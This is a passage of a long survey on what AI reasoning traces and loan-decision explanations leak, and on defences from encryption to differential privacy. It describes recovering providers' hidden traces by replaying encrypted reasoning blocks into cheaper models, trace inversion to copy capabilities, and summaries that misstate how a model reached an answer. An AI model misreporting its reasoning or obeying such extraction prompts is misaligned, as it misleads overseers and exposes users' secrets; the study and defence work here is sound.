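A visible reasoning trace gives an eavesdropper more packets to analyse. McDonald and Bar Or projected precision at 50% recall of 100% for DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, and 2.8% for DeepSeek's V3 chat model. That gap reflects a difference of only about four false alarms in the test, and the models differ in other ways. Longer text may help an attacker recognise a topic but not reconstruct the words, since NetEcho's accuracy fell as the text got longer.

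The length of the reasoning can itself be informative. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine several kinds of thinking, found that nearly every model produced longer reasoning for harder questions. If the same is true of loan applications, a long trace could suggest that the decision was close. Hiding the trace might not remove this clue, because the pause before the answer could still show how long the model had been reasoning.

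Visible reasoning also makes it harder to check text before the customer sees it. The trace comes first, so a customer could read another person's data in it before the model refuses to disclose that data in its answer. If the bank checks everything before showing it, a trace of 2,000 tokens generated at 50 tokens per second adds 40 seconds to the wait.

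## Hiding, summarising and encrypting reasoning

If a provider never sends its model's raw reasoning trace, an eavesdropper has fewer packets to measure and a competitor has less to train on. OpenAI has withheld raw traces since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Anthropic and Google now do too. Their customers get a summary of the reasoning, an encrypted copy they cannot read, or both.

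### OpenAI's reasons for hiding traces

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace among its reasons for hiding the raw trace from users. OpenAI wanted to be able to check traces for signs, for example, that a model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning freely. A model trained to keep its trace polite and within policy might learn to leave things out while still acting on them. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the trace on its policies or on users' preferences, and it did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought".

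Monitoring only requires that the traces be left untrained, so OpenAI could in principle publish them with a warning. The argument for secrecy is that customers might complain about offensive traces, and the company would then be tempted to train the offensive parts away, which would make the traces unreliable for monitoring. But this does not explain why a bank may not see the traces of its own loan decisions. Competitive advantage is a better explanation, because a rival could open an account under another company's name and see the traces too.

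A later developer guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives only safety as the reason for showing summaries instead of traces. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages. It said it teaches its models to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer, to make up for part of the loss. The experiments with planted hints suggest how much an answer can still leave out.

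### What customers receive

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning trace. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, customers of Claude Mythos Preview cannot switch off the model's reasoning and by default receive none of it in readable form. No setting returns the raw trace, although McCanna, a user who read the documentation, reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the documentation offered full output under an enterprise agreement.

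OpenAI has a similar policy but leaves room to change it, saying that its hosted models will not offer the raw trace "for the time being". Google's Gemini models show summaries, according to Lu and colleagues. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested the services that summer for *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and found that all three providers also give customers an encrypted reasoning block.

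A provider can also hide only part of a trace. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude models through Amazon's cloud, describes responses in which some blocks of reasoning are readable and the service has encrypted others "for safety reasons". It advises developers to explain this to their users. Readers can at least see where something is missing, which a smooth summary hides.

### Why customers store what they cannot read

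Suppose a bank's loan model reasons about an application and then calls the bank's software to get a credit report. The software sends the report in a new request. Many interfaces don't retain the conversation between requests, so the software has to resend all of it. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again why the report was needed.

The provider could store the trace, but storage costs money, and some customers use a mode in which the provider keeps none of their data. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that in such cases the customer's software has to carry the conversation forward. Encryption lets the provider give the customer the trace without revealing its contents.

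The providers appear to use *authenticated encryption*, which makes text unreadable and exposes any change to it. Matthew Green found that changing any of the encrypted data produced an error. Detecting changes matters because a model treats the returned trace as its own reasoning. If the bank's customers could rewrite the trace, they could insert a false finding that they had passed a credit check.

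### Training a student from summaries

A summary leaves out most of the trace, but a competitor can train a model to fill in the rest. *Trace inversion*, the method that *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* introduces, starts from an open model whose full traces anyone can read. One model shortens these traces into summaries like those that commercial services show. An *inversion model* then learns the reverse task, which is to write a long trace from a question, an answer and a summary. Its training minimises

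−log p(t | x, y, b),

where x is the question, y the answer, b the summary and t the open model's real trace. The competitor applies the inversion model to the commercial model's answers and summaries, and trains a student on the traces it writes.

The researchers tested this on GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, with 10,000 questions. The table shows the scores of one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench). R1 is the open model that supplied the traces for training the inversion model.

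| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Its answers and inverted traces, using summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| Its answers and inverted traces, without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries made models worse, probably because the summaries mention steps without including the work, as in "I'll compute k as a + b" with no computation after it. However, the averages that Lu and colleagues report for open models imply that students trained on summaries scored about 1.7 times as high as students trained on answers alone.

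The student learned far more from inverted traces than from answers, but most of the benefit may have come from R1. A student trained on R1's traces, which are free to download, matched the first student on JEEBench and scored only 3.8 points lower on MATH500. Another student, based on Llama 3.1, did better on both tests when trained on R1's traces than on inverted ones. GPT-5.4 mini's output therefore added little marginal leakage for a competitor who already had R1.

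Inversion should matter more when the commercial model is much stronger than any open one. To imitate that situation, the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the weak model's own traces lowered the Qwen student's JEEBench score to 19.7%. Training on inverted traces raised it to 31.6%, only 3.3 points above the untrained student's score. On programming problems, inverted traces brought no gain with either model.

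These experiments were small, however. Collecting the 10,000 answers cost about $173, and increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the Qwen student's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%. Turning off summaries would not have prevented the copying, since it lowered the student's score by only 4.2 points on MATH500 and 2.1 on JEEBench.

The researchers consider it irrelevant whether an inverted trace matches the real one, as long as the student improves. They could not compare the two for GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden, but they could for R1. An inversion model trained on the weak model's traces wrote texts about 81% as long as R1's, with a word-overlap score of 53 out of 100, compared with 35 for a model that was simply asked to write a trace. In one test, students trained on inverted traces scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 72.2% for students trained on R1's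 real traces. Real traces contain wrong turns, which an inversion model that already has the answer tends to leave out.

A competitor can therefore train a model on invented reasoning, but someone checking a decision needs the real reasoning, so hiding the trace harms the reviewer more. For example, if a bank's model refused an application because of the applicant's postcode, an inverted trace might instead give a calculation about debt. That trace would be good training material, but it would mislead the reviewer about why the application was refused.

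Lu and colleagues also extracted hidden reasoning, using a different method and only open models. Student models trained on the extracted reasoning did 96.7% as well as those trained on the original models' internal traces.

### Encrypted blocks that worked in the wrong place

In May 2026, Matthew Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reasoning blocks copied unaltered into a different conversation, even one in another customer's account. The most likely explanation was that each provider used a single key to protect all its customers' reasoning. The model usually showed no sign of having used the copied block, but in one test its reply to one account included a social security number from a conversation in another.

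OpenAI said it could not reproduce the finding. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers. Matthew Green called Anthropic's decision fine, except that it meant trusting developers. He still urged both companies to tie each block to the account and conversation it came from, before someone found a more harmful use for the blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues found one within weeks. They tested Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July 2026 and found that blocks were not tied to one conversation or one user. Most were not tied to one model either, but only Claude Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks, and older GPT models could not use blocks from the GPT-5.6 series. All the Gemini models they list could use each other's blocks.

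This mattered because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. The provider's models could read the block even though the customer couldn't, so it stayed secret only if every compatible model refused to repeat its contents. Providers train their strongest models to refuse, but their cheaper models are less well protected. The researchers used the cheaper models to recover what appear to be nearly complete traces from all three providers.

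Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so they compared lengths. They report that in tests with 120 programming problems per model, 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the length the provider had billed for. A close match in length makes large omissions unlikely, though it does not prove that the wording is the same. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary.

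### Private data in published sessions

People who build software with AI agents often publish the logs of their sessions, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. In 328 sessions, or 4.9%, the hidden reasoning contained at least one real sensitive item. Excluding benchmark tests with invented people, the items included 62 keys to online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

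Attempts to remove private details from a session repeatedly caused leaks. When a user asked the agent to remove these details before publication, the model first listed them in its reasoning. The user then published a log that looked clean but still contained the list, in a block that nobody was supposed to be able to open.

The researchers found 704 sensitive items in the hidden reasoning of real users' sessions, and 640 of them also appeared in the readable part of the log. The other 64, about 9%, appeared only in the hidden reasoning, so even a careful user could not have found and removed them. The counts are approximate because a language model decided what was sensitive. The researchers expect private logs to contain more such data than public ones, which seems likely for a bank whose assistant handles applications all day.

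### The fixes and their costs

All three providers acknowledged the second report, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer recover traces in the same way. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the main fix was to build information about the conversation into the block, so that it works only in that conversation and with the model that produced it.

According to Anthropic, for the accounts and models concerned, its interface returns an error if anyone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block. Many applications make such changes for legitimate reasons. A bank's software might replace the first half of a long conversation with a short summary to save money, or correct a wrong figure in an earlier message. The bank can avoid the error by dropping the affected blocks, but the model then continues without the reasoning they contained.

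Panfilov and colleagues compare several remedies. In the simplest, the provider includes the customer's account number in the block and rejects the block if it arrives from any other account. This would stop strangers from reading blocks found in published logs, and the provider would not have to store anything. But a competitor who obtained the block from its own account would pass this check.

A stronger remedy also ties each block to the one before it. The provider attaches to the next block the value

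H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁),

where τₙ is the preceding trace, the salts are extra values mixed in, and ‖ means that the parts are joined together. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. A block taken out of its conversation would no longer match its surroundings. If the chain had to be complete, however, a customer could not delete old messages or try two continuations of the same conversation. The researchers therefore suggest checking only that the remaining blocks are in their original order. They concede that someone could still replay an entire conversation from the beginning, although that costs more than replaying one block.

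Keeping traces on the provider's own servers would remove the problem, because the customer would receive a random reference number that contains nothing to decode. But the provider would have to pay for the storage and run a more complicated service. The arrangement also doesn't suit customers who chose to have the provider retain nothing, such as a bank that doesn't want applicants' data on another company's servers.

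None of these measures protects blocks that people have already published. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old keys and refuse to decode anything made with them, which also breaks saved conversations that customers want to resume. The researchers propose a transition period in which customers can exchange old blocks for new ones after proving the sessions are theirs.

The researchers call the trace "semi-hidden" even with perfect binding, because the right model in the right conversation can still read it and might be prompted to repeat it. The length of the reasoning also remains visible. Matthew Green showed in a test that block sizes and response times could reveal a secret in a model's instructions even though the answers never stated it, and concluded that better encryption would not help. A provider could instead delete each trace as soon as the model has answered.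 Some already offer this, but the model then no longer has a record of how it reached its earlier conclusions.

### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Some researchers would rather show customers a reasoning trace that other models can't easily learn from than hide the trace. Ding and colleagues designed PART for this purpose. It cuts words like "hmm" and puts conclusions first. A small 1.5-billion-parameter model does the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computation when the main model is as large as R1.

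PART keeps much more of the trace than a summary does. When the researchers cut the original traces into pieces and searched for close matches, they found 91% of the pieces in PART's versions and 18% in summaries. But PART's protection is modest. The student with 32 billion parameters lost about seven percentage points on AIME 2024, a school mathematics exam with 15 questions. That is about one correct answer per exam, a loss a competitor might well accept.

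Older methods change the text more drastically. *Antidistillation sampling* changes which words the model picks as it writes, so that a student model trained on the text learns the wrong things. DOGe retrains the model's last layer for the same purpose. Hartman and colleagues show that the resulting traces can fall into loops, switch topic abruptly or contain nonsense, such as "savings account vertical straight line" in a simple word problem. These faults annoy customers and let competitors detect and discard the spoiled traces.

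Their own method, TARS, makes fewer changes and is designed to be hard to notice. It scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from later parts of the trace, then deletes a limited number of influential ones, leaving the final answer unchanged. It first deletes sentences that express doubt, plan the next step or check earlier work, because they shape the reasoning without adding facts or calculations. If the provider deletes more sentences, the student learns less, but the deletions are easier to detect.

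Hartman and colleagues describe this as a game in which the provider moves first. The provider alters the traces to leave the student as weak as possible even if the competitor trains on them in the best way available, while keeping them close to what the model would normally write. TARS consistently hindered students in their experiments, but the students had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the method would hinder a competitor's large model.

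PART and TARS leave the answers unchanged. A competitor who finds the visible traces unhelpful can therefore ignore them and use trace inversion to generate new ones from only the questions and answers. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* concludes that making traces hard to imitate reduces transparency for users without preventing the theft of capabilities. That conclusion is too sweeping, because inversion brought only small gains when the competitor had no good open model to start from.

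### Whether edited traces mislead readers

Suppose a bank's model writes "Maybe this payslip is from last year. I should check" and then accepts the payslip anyway. TARS would remove this kind of sentence first. The facts and sums would remain, but the model's doubt, which in this case was the most useful part of the trace, would be gone. A reviewer would see a confident assessment and have no reason to look at the payslip.

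PART seems less harmful, since "hmm" tells a reviewer little, but changing the order of a trace can also hide a fault. If a model states its conclusion first and only then looks for support, a reader has reason to suspect that the stated reasons did not produce the result. PART puts conclusions first everywhere, so a reviewer could no longer tell whether a model reasoned its way to a refusal or started with it.

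Participants in Ding and colleagues' questionnaire mostly judged the rewritten traces to be about as informative as the originals. They were asked how much information a text seemed to contain, not to work out from it how the model had reached its answer. A better test would plant a hint or an error, show some reviewers the original trace and others the edited one, and count how many in each group found the hint or error.

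A provider could reduce the harm by telling readers that it edits traces. If it edited all of them, this disclosure would barely weaken the defence, because a competitor would have no unedited traces to select. The disclosure would matter a lot to a bank, which might otherwise present an edited trace to a regulator as a record of what its model did.

### Summaries that do not match the reasoning

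The recovered traces gave outsiders a rare chance to compare commercial summaries with the original reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues noticed many unfaithful summaries but did not measure how common they were. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a geometry problem from a mathematics competition. According to the summary, the model worked through the triangles methodically and looked for a pattern. But in the recovered trace, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before calculating anything.

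A lending model might do something similar by opening its trace with "refuse" and then collecting reasons, while the summary reports only the reasons. The trace itself can leave out what drove the decision, and the summary can leave out more. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a bank that bases its letters on summaries cannot check that the letters describe that procedure.

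Summaries can also make reasoning look more orderly than it was. Some of the recovered GPT traces are broken phrases that a person can barely follow, and the researchers object that a fluent summary hides this. Hartman and colleagues cite studies in which summarising introduced false statements or obscured important steps. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* reports that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are about a quarter as long as its traces, so the shortening alone removes a lot.

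### What users and outside researchers lose

McCanna opened the logs that the programming tool Claude Code had saved on his computer and found a 600-character encrypted block where he had expected the reasoning. This is mainly an annoyance for a private user, but a bank in the same position would be storing applicants' personal data that it couldn't read or correct. It couldn't tell an applicant what data the block contained, and it could remove one detail only by deleting the whole block.

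Customers who share logs face the same difficulty, because they can clean only the text they see. Panfilov and colleagues advise them to remove every reasoning block before publishing, and to treat secrets in blocks they have already shared as exposed. The encryption protected the providers' methods but created a privacy risk that customers could neither see nor fix. The researchers want providers to at least disclose when personal data enters hidden reasoning and how they protect it.

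Hiding traces also limits who can check the models. For example, outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's monitoring tests on its hidden traces. For a short time in 2026, outsiders could read commercial models' reasoning, until the providers closed the gap that exposed it. Panfilov and colleagues describe other researchers using this access to test long-standing guesses about how those models work through problems and what they write about the tests they are taking. Giving selected auditors access would restore some of this scrutiny, but would still exclude other people who might notice something the auditors miss.

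Panfilov and colleagues think it can be useful for a model to consider harmful information in its reasoning without passing it on, so they do not conclude that every trace should be public. As a compromise, they suggest that providers consider ending encryption for models that are no longer at the frontier. Customers might still dislike what they read, as OpenAI worries, but a company has little reason to retrain a model it is about to replace. The commercial loss might also be small, since competitors can already train on the traces of open models such as R1.

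## Making explanations leak less

A lender can't withhold an explanation it owes an applicant, although a provider can keep a reasoning trace to itself. To reduce what the explanation leaks, the lender can make it less exact, add noise, protect the records its model learned from, or limit how many explanations anyone can get. These changes protect different things, and most make the explanation less useful to the applicant.

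### Coarser answers

Take the lender that approves a loan when 3 × income − 4 × debt is at least 50, in thousands. An applicant with an income of 32 and a debt of 20 would have passed with a debt of 11.5. Suppose the lender rounds such limits down to a multiple of 5 and reports 10. The advice still works, but the applicant repays 1.5 more than necessary. Rounding to the nearest multiple would be worse, because a limit of 13 would become 15 and the lender would refuse an applicant who followed the advice.

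A single rounded answer no longer gives an exact point on the decision boundary. But an attacker can still locate a boundary point by varying the income until the reported limit jumps from 10 to 15, which happens at an income of 36.67. Seven applications with incomes between 30 and 40 locate this jump to within 0.1. Two jumps give the whole line, so rounding removes most of the marginal leakage, but an attacker can still recover the rule with about as many applications as they would need with bare decisions.

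A list of main reasons, such as "debt too high" and "income too low", contains no amounts, so an attacker can't recover the applicant's income from it as they could from exact Shapley values. The list probably also helps little with copying the model, since Magara and colleagues found that knowing the top-ranked features made no significant difference. However, the applicant doesn't learn whether to repay 1,000 or 10,000 of their debt.

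Offering one counterfactual instead of several also slows an attacker. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000 could qualify by cutting the debt to 10,000 or raising the income to 43,300. A letter that gives both options reveals two points on the boundary, which are enough to work out the whole rule if it uses only two features. A letter with only the first option is safer, but useless to someone who can't repay 10,000 but could find a better-paid job. The lender could reduce this problem by asking applicants in advance which features they can change.

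Changing the distance measure harms the applicant least. If the lender minimises the total change instead of the straight-line distance, the same applicant just has to owe 10 less, rather than earn 4.8 more and owe 6.4 less. The advice is simpler, and by Otto and colleagues' theorem, an attacker needs up to 21 answers instead of one to copy a linear model with 20 features. Minimising the largest single change gives the same protection but worse advice. This applicant would have to earn 5.7 more and owe 5.7 less, and with 20 features, an applicant would usually have to change all of them.

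Even the safer measures reveal the decision for more than one application. Otto and colleagues show that an exact counterfactual also reveals the decision for every application closer to the original. If the smallest change that would lead to approval is 10, any combination of changes that adds up to less than 10 still leads to refusal.

### Adding noise

Suppose the applicant at (30, 20) has Shapley values of −30 for income and −20 for debt, and the lender adds a random error with a standard deviation of 8 to each value. If it draws a fresh error every time, an attacker can request the same explanation n times and take the average, whose error has a standard deviation of

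8 / √n.

After 64 requests this is 8 / 8 = 1, so the noise has almost gone.

The lender can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and returning it whenever someone resubmits the same application. If the first answer for income was −22, 64 copies still average −22. But an attacker who wants the rule can submit many different applications, each of which gets its own noise, and fit a line through the answers. Storing answers therefore protects one person's values better than it protects the model.

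Someone who steals a customer's report sees each noisy value only once, so they can't average out the noise. But they can divide the income value by its weight of 3, which reduces the error from 8 to about 2.7. They would typically estimate an income of 30,000 to within 3,000, so this much noise does little to hide it.

The same noise can mislead the applicant. Income matters more than debt here by 10 points, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, debt will appear more important in about 19% of letters. An American lender must state the principal reasons for its decision, so it could break the law by naming the wrong one.

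Ben Hmida and colleagues also used DeepLeak to test more selective changes to explanations of images. For methods without settings, such as saliency maps, DeepLeak cuts off extreme values (clipping), sets very small ones to zero (masking) and then adds noise. For methods such as SHAP and LIME, it searches for settings that leak less, for example by dividing the picture into fewer regions. The researchers report that these changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and utility by at most 3.3% on average.

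That utility figure measures how much an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, and counts a more stable explanation as more useful. A tool that returned the same blank map for every picture would get a perfect score, so the figure is weak evidence that the explanations help readers. The study did not test whether people could still learn anything from the altered explanations.

Some methods still leaked a lot. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on Integrated Gradients for traffic signs identified 15.9% of members after the changes, down from 43.5%. For Anchors on CIFAR-100, the figure fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. DeepLeak chose its settings by running the same attack it used to measure the result, so a different attack might recover more. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that their changes have no formal guarantee.

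Noise did far less against an attack that copies models. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Yan and colleagues slightly altered each explanation before releasing it. The accuracy of the copied model changed by 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that a copy learns from many explanations, so individual errors partly cancel out. The two studies used different kinds of perturbation, but a bank can't assume that noise which hides membership also prevents copying.

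### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides the formal guarantee that DeepLeak lacks. Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

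The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect what the lender releases. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 11% more likely with a particular record than with a different one in its place. At ε = 1, it can be up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8, nearly 3,000 times. Many practical versions also let a result's probability exceed these limits by a tiny amount, δ.

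A common way to meet the definition is to add noise whose scale is the greatest difference one record could make to the result, divided by ε. Suppose a refusal letter states the average length of 1,000 approved loans, none longer than 60 months. Replacing one loan can change the average by at most 0.06 months. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 0.6 months, so a true average of 18 might appear as 18.5. The average is still almost as informative to the applicant, because each loan affects it so little that little noise is needed.

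Later processing cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee. If a lender trains its model with differential privacy, any explanation calculated from only that model and the applicant's own details has the same guarantee, however many explanations the lender sends. But an explanation method that goes back to the original records, for example to find a similar customer, needs its own protection.

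If the lender instead draws fresh noise for each explanation computed from the original records, the privacy losses add up. Twenty explanations at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit on the ratio from 1.1 to 7.4. Repeating a stored answer adds no further privacy loss.

To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually limit how far each record can move the model's parameters in one step and add noise to every step. This can make the model much less accurate. Huang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 5,000 records of home equity borrowers. Its accuracy on new records was 85% without differential privacy, 56% at ε = 1 and 53% at ε = 0.5, so a lender that protected its old customers this way would make many wrong decisions about new ones.

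The loss of accuracy depends on the data and the model. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on two other datasets. For brain-wave recordings, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% at ε = 1 and to 90% at ε = 10. For a dataset that uses Wi-Fi signals to identify a building, accuracy fell from 100% to 40% at ε = 1 and to 86% at ε = 10.

A large ε reduces accuracy less but may guarantee very little privacy. Under the definition, a membership attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can therefore identify at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, but there is practically no limit if ε is 8. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8 for comparison with DeepLeak. The attack on SHAP identified no members, down from 5.0%, but the attack on Anchors still identified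 41.8%, down from 45.4%.

Ezzeddine and colleagues' 2026 study also tested whether releasing counterfactuals weakens a model trained this way. On the brain-wave data at ε = 3, the accuracy of their membership attack rose from 27% to 79% when the attacker could see counterfactuals. This increase overstates the added leakage, because an attacker without counterfactuals could have been right 73% of the time by reversing every answer. Counterfactuals could still add leakage here because the model's guarantee did not cover the explanation method, which itself draws on the original training records.

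Differentially private training does not prevent someone from copying the model. Suppose it changes the lender's weights from 3 and −4 to 3.1 and −3.8. An exact counterfactual under straight-line distance reveals the new weights, which the lender now uses, just as easily as it revealed the old ones.

It also doesn't protect new applicants, because an attacker can still work out their income and debt from their Shapley values. Oksuz and colleagues argue that protecting applicants formally would require a separate definition that limits how much the explained record itself can affect the explanation.

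### Private counterfactuals

Researchers have also added differential privacy to the explanation instead of the model, so that decisions don't become less accurate. Huang and colleagues add noise to the applicant's predicted probability, clip the result to between 0 and 1, and use it to calculate how much the applicant's data must change to get a different decision. In their tests, a membership attack based on the distance to the counterfactual did no better than guessing.

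However, the noise makes the advice much worse. At ε = 1, it is about as large as the whole range of probabilities. If an applicant has a predicted probability of 30% and approval requires 50%, the noisy value would be above 50% about 41% of the time, and the recommended change would then point in the wrong direction. About 37% of the time, the noisy value would be cut off at 0, where the formula gives an infinite change. Distances were more realistic at values of ε from 5 to 20, but these offer much weaker protection.

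This method doesn't hide a linear model either. The recommended change is a multiple of the weights, so noise can alter its length or reverse it, but the ratio between its parts stays the same. Advice to earn 4.8 more and owe 6.4 less might become 9 more and 12 less, which is still a ratio of 3 to 4. Huang and colleagues treat this calculation as later processing that preserves the guarantee. But the calculation uses the original weights, which depend on the training data, so the guarantee covers only the noisy probability.

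*Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adds noise only once, so its privacy guarantee holds for any number of requests. The noise goes into the training objective of a network that compresses records. Averaging the compressed records in each class gives a typical approved case and a typical refused case. The search for each counterfactual then uses these noisy averages, the application and the lender's model.

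The paper reports that this reduces model extraction, membership inference and attribute inference. However, its definition keeps the lender's model fixed while the dataset changes by one record, so it limits what the averages reveal about that record, but not what the model learned from it.

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a neural network to generate counterfactuals and added noise during training to make them private. They then tried to copy a model that predicts whether borrowers will get into financial difficulty. With 50 to 200 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 83% to 87% of cases when the service gave ordinary counterfactuals, and on 60% to 75% when it gave private ones. The attack did about as well without any counterfactuals as with private ones,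 so the private ones leaked little extra information about the model.

The private counterfactuals were also less helpful. Following one raised the predicted probability of the desired outcome by 0.121 on average, compared with 0.243 for an ordinary one. The private ones resembled real borrowers no more than random inputs did. In the housing data, by contrast, private counterfactuals raised the probability slightly more than ordinary ones. The researchers explained randomly generated inputs, so the effect on real applicants is uncertain. They also did not report ε, which makes the strength of the formal guarantee unclear.

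Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that a model can't be copied. The attack probably weakened because the private counterfactuals revealed less about the decision boundary, but applicants need that information too.

### Query limits and anomaly detection

A limit on requests works best against attacks that need a lot of them, such as copying a deep image network with 2.5 million queries. It can't stop an attack that needs only one exact answer. It also does little against an attack that needs 21 answers, because if a lender allows five per account, the attacker can get them all with five accounts.

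Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns of requests instead of just counting them. Aïvodji and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, warn that copying a model with few counterfactuals can look like normal use, and that an attacker can spread queries over many identities. A bank can make false accounts harder to open by checking identity documents, but this doesn't stop real customers from pooling their letters.

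Strict limits also affect honest applicants, who may want to compare several ways of qualifying. A debt adviser who submits applications for many clients could look like an attacker.

### Protecting every output

Defending one output can leave another unprotected. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to hinder membership attacks, but doesn't change the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 when they used explanations to attack a model protected by MemGuard. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5.

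Outputs can also reveal more together than separately. If a bank shows the same Shapley value in a letter and on its website, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 to each, an attacker can average the two and reduce the standard deviation to 5.7. Rounding a counterfactual offers little protection if the same letter contains exact Shapley values from which an attacker can calculate the model's weights. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend testing a service against the strongest attack on all its outputs combined.

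The table compares the defences by what they protect and what they cost the reader.

| Defence | Model or rule | Training records | Applicant's own data | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges or rounded values | Slows copying | No guarantee | Hides exact values | May change more than necessary |
| Main reasons only | Hides amounts and weights | No guarantee | Hides most values | No amount to aim for |
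| One counterfactual instead of several | Slows copying | No guarantee | Little effect | Fewer ways to qualify |
| Minimising total change | Linear model: up to p + 1 answers needed instead of one | No guarantee | Little effect | Small; advice may be simpler |
| Fresh noise | Weak; averages out | Weak if attackers can repeat requests | Blurs a single stolen report | May name the wrong main reason |
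| Stored noisy answers | Weak against many different applications | No guarantee unless calibrated | Blurs repeated and stolen reports | Same errors as fresh noise |
| DeepLeak's changes | Not tested | Large reductions, but some methods still leak | Not tested | Unknown; no tests with readers |
| Differentially private training | No protection from copying | Formal guarantee, weak if ε is large | None | Less accurate decisions |
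| Private counterfactuals | Less copying in tests | Partial; depends on the method | No guarantee | Weaker or misleading advice |
| Query limits and anomaly detection | Useful only if an attack needs many queries | Can slow repeated attacks | None once a report is stolen | Fewer plans to compare |
| Noise on confidence scores (MemGuard) | Not designed for this | Protects scores, not explanations | None | Less exact scores |

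## Giving different people different levels of detail

In *tiered disclosure*, a lender prepares several explanations of the same decision for different recipients, whereas rounding, noise and shorter lists change a single explanation that everyone gets. The lender might send the applicant a letter with the main reasons and give a regulator the full rule. It has to check each recipient's identity first, because that determines what they see.

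Interface designers use a similar term, *progressive disclosure*, for a different practice. Each reader sees a short explanation first and can open more detail, for instance by clicking "How did we calculate this?". This saves readers effort but doesn't restrict access. Anyone who can click the button, including an attacker, can read everything behind it, so a lender that puts exact Shapley values there has released them.

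In the 2025 dissertation *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar tested layered explanations with 30 users of a text generator and concluded that explanations must not reveal enough for a user to game the system. Tiers can prevent that by limiting the detail each recipient may get, which layers can't do. A lender can also combine the two, using layers to arrange on the page whatever detail a recipient's tier allows.

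### What readers do with detail on request

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is by adding up weights for individual words. One version showed only the overall rating. The other also coloured each word by its contribution, much like a feature attribution. The 74 participants expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. After using both, they were evenly split, with 37 preferring each version, and they trusted the two equally.

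About a quarter of those who preferred the plain version thought it took the context of their writing into account. But both versions used the same word-by-word model, so seeing less detail had led these people to overrate it. The colours also made mistakes visible. One participant rejected the coloured version mainly because it marked "isolated", the most negative word in the text, as unimportant.

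In a second study, based on interviews, participants objected even to correct details. The model rated the word "I" as slightly negative, consistent with research on depression, but participants thought it should be neutral. Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors, and letting users ask for more. That may suit a mood tracker, but an applicant who has been refused needs to find any errors.

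Newer studies apply the idea to reasoning traces. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people traces from DeepSeek-R1, as raw text or in two layouts with short summaries that opened into the original text. Participants described the model's strategy better with the layouts (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with raw text (1). However, when asked to find the step where the model became confident, 13 succeeded with one layout, 11 with raw text and 8 with the other layout. A second model had written the summaries, so readers who didn't open the original text depended on that model too.

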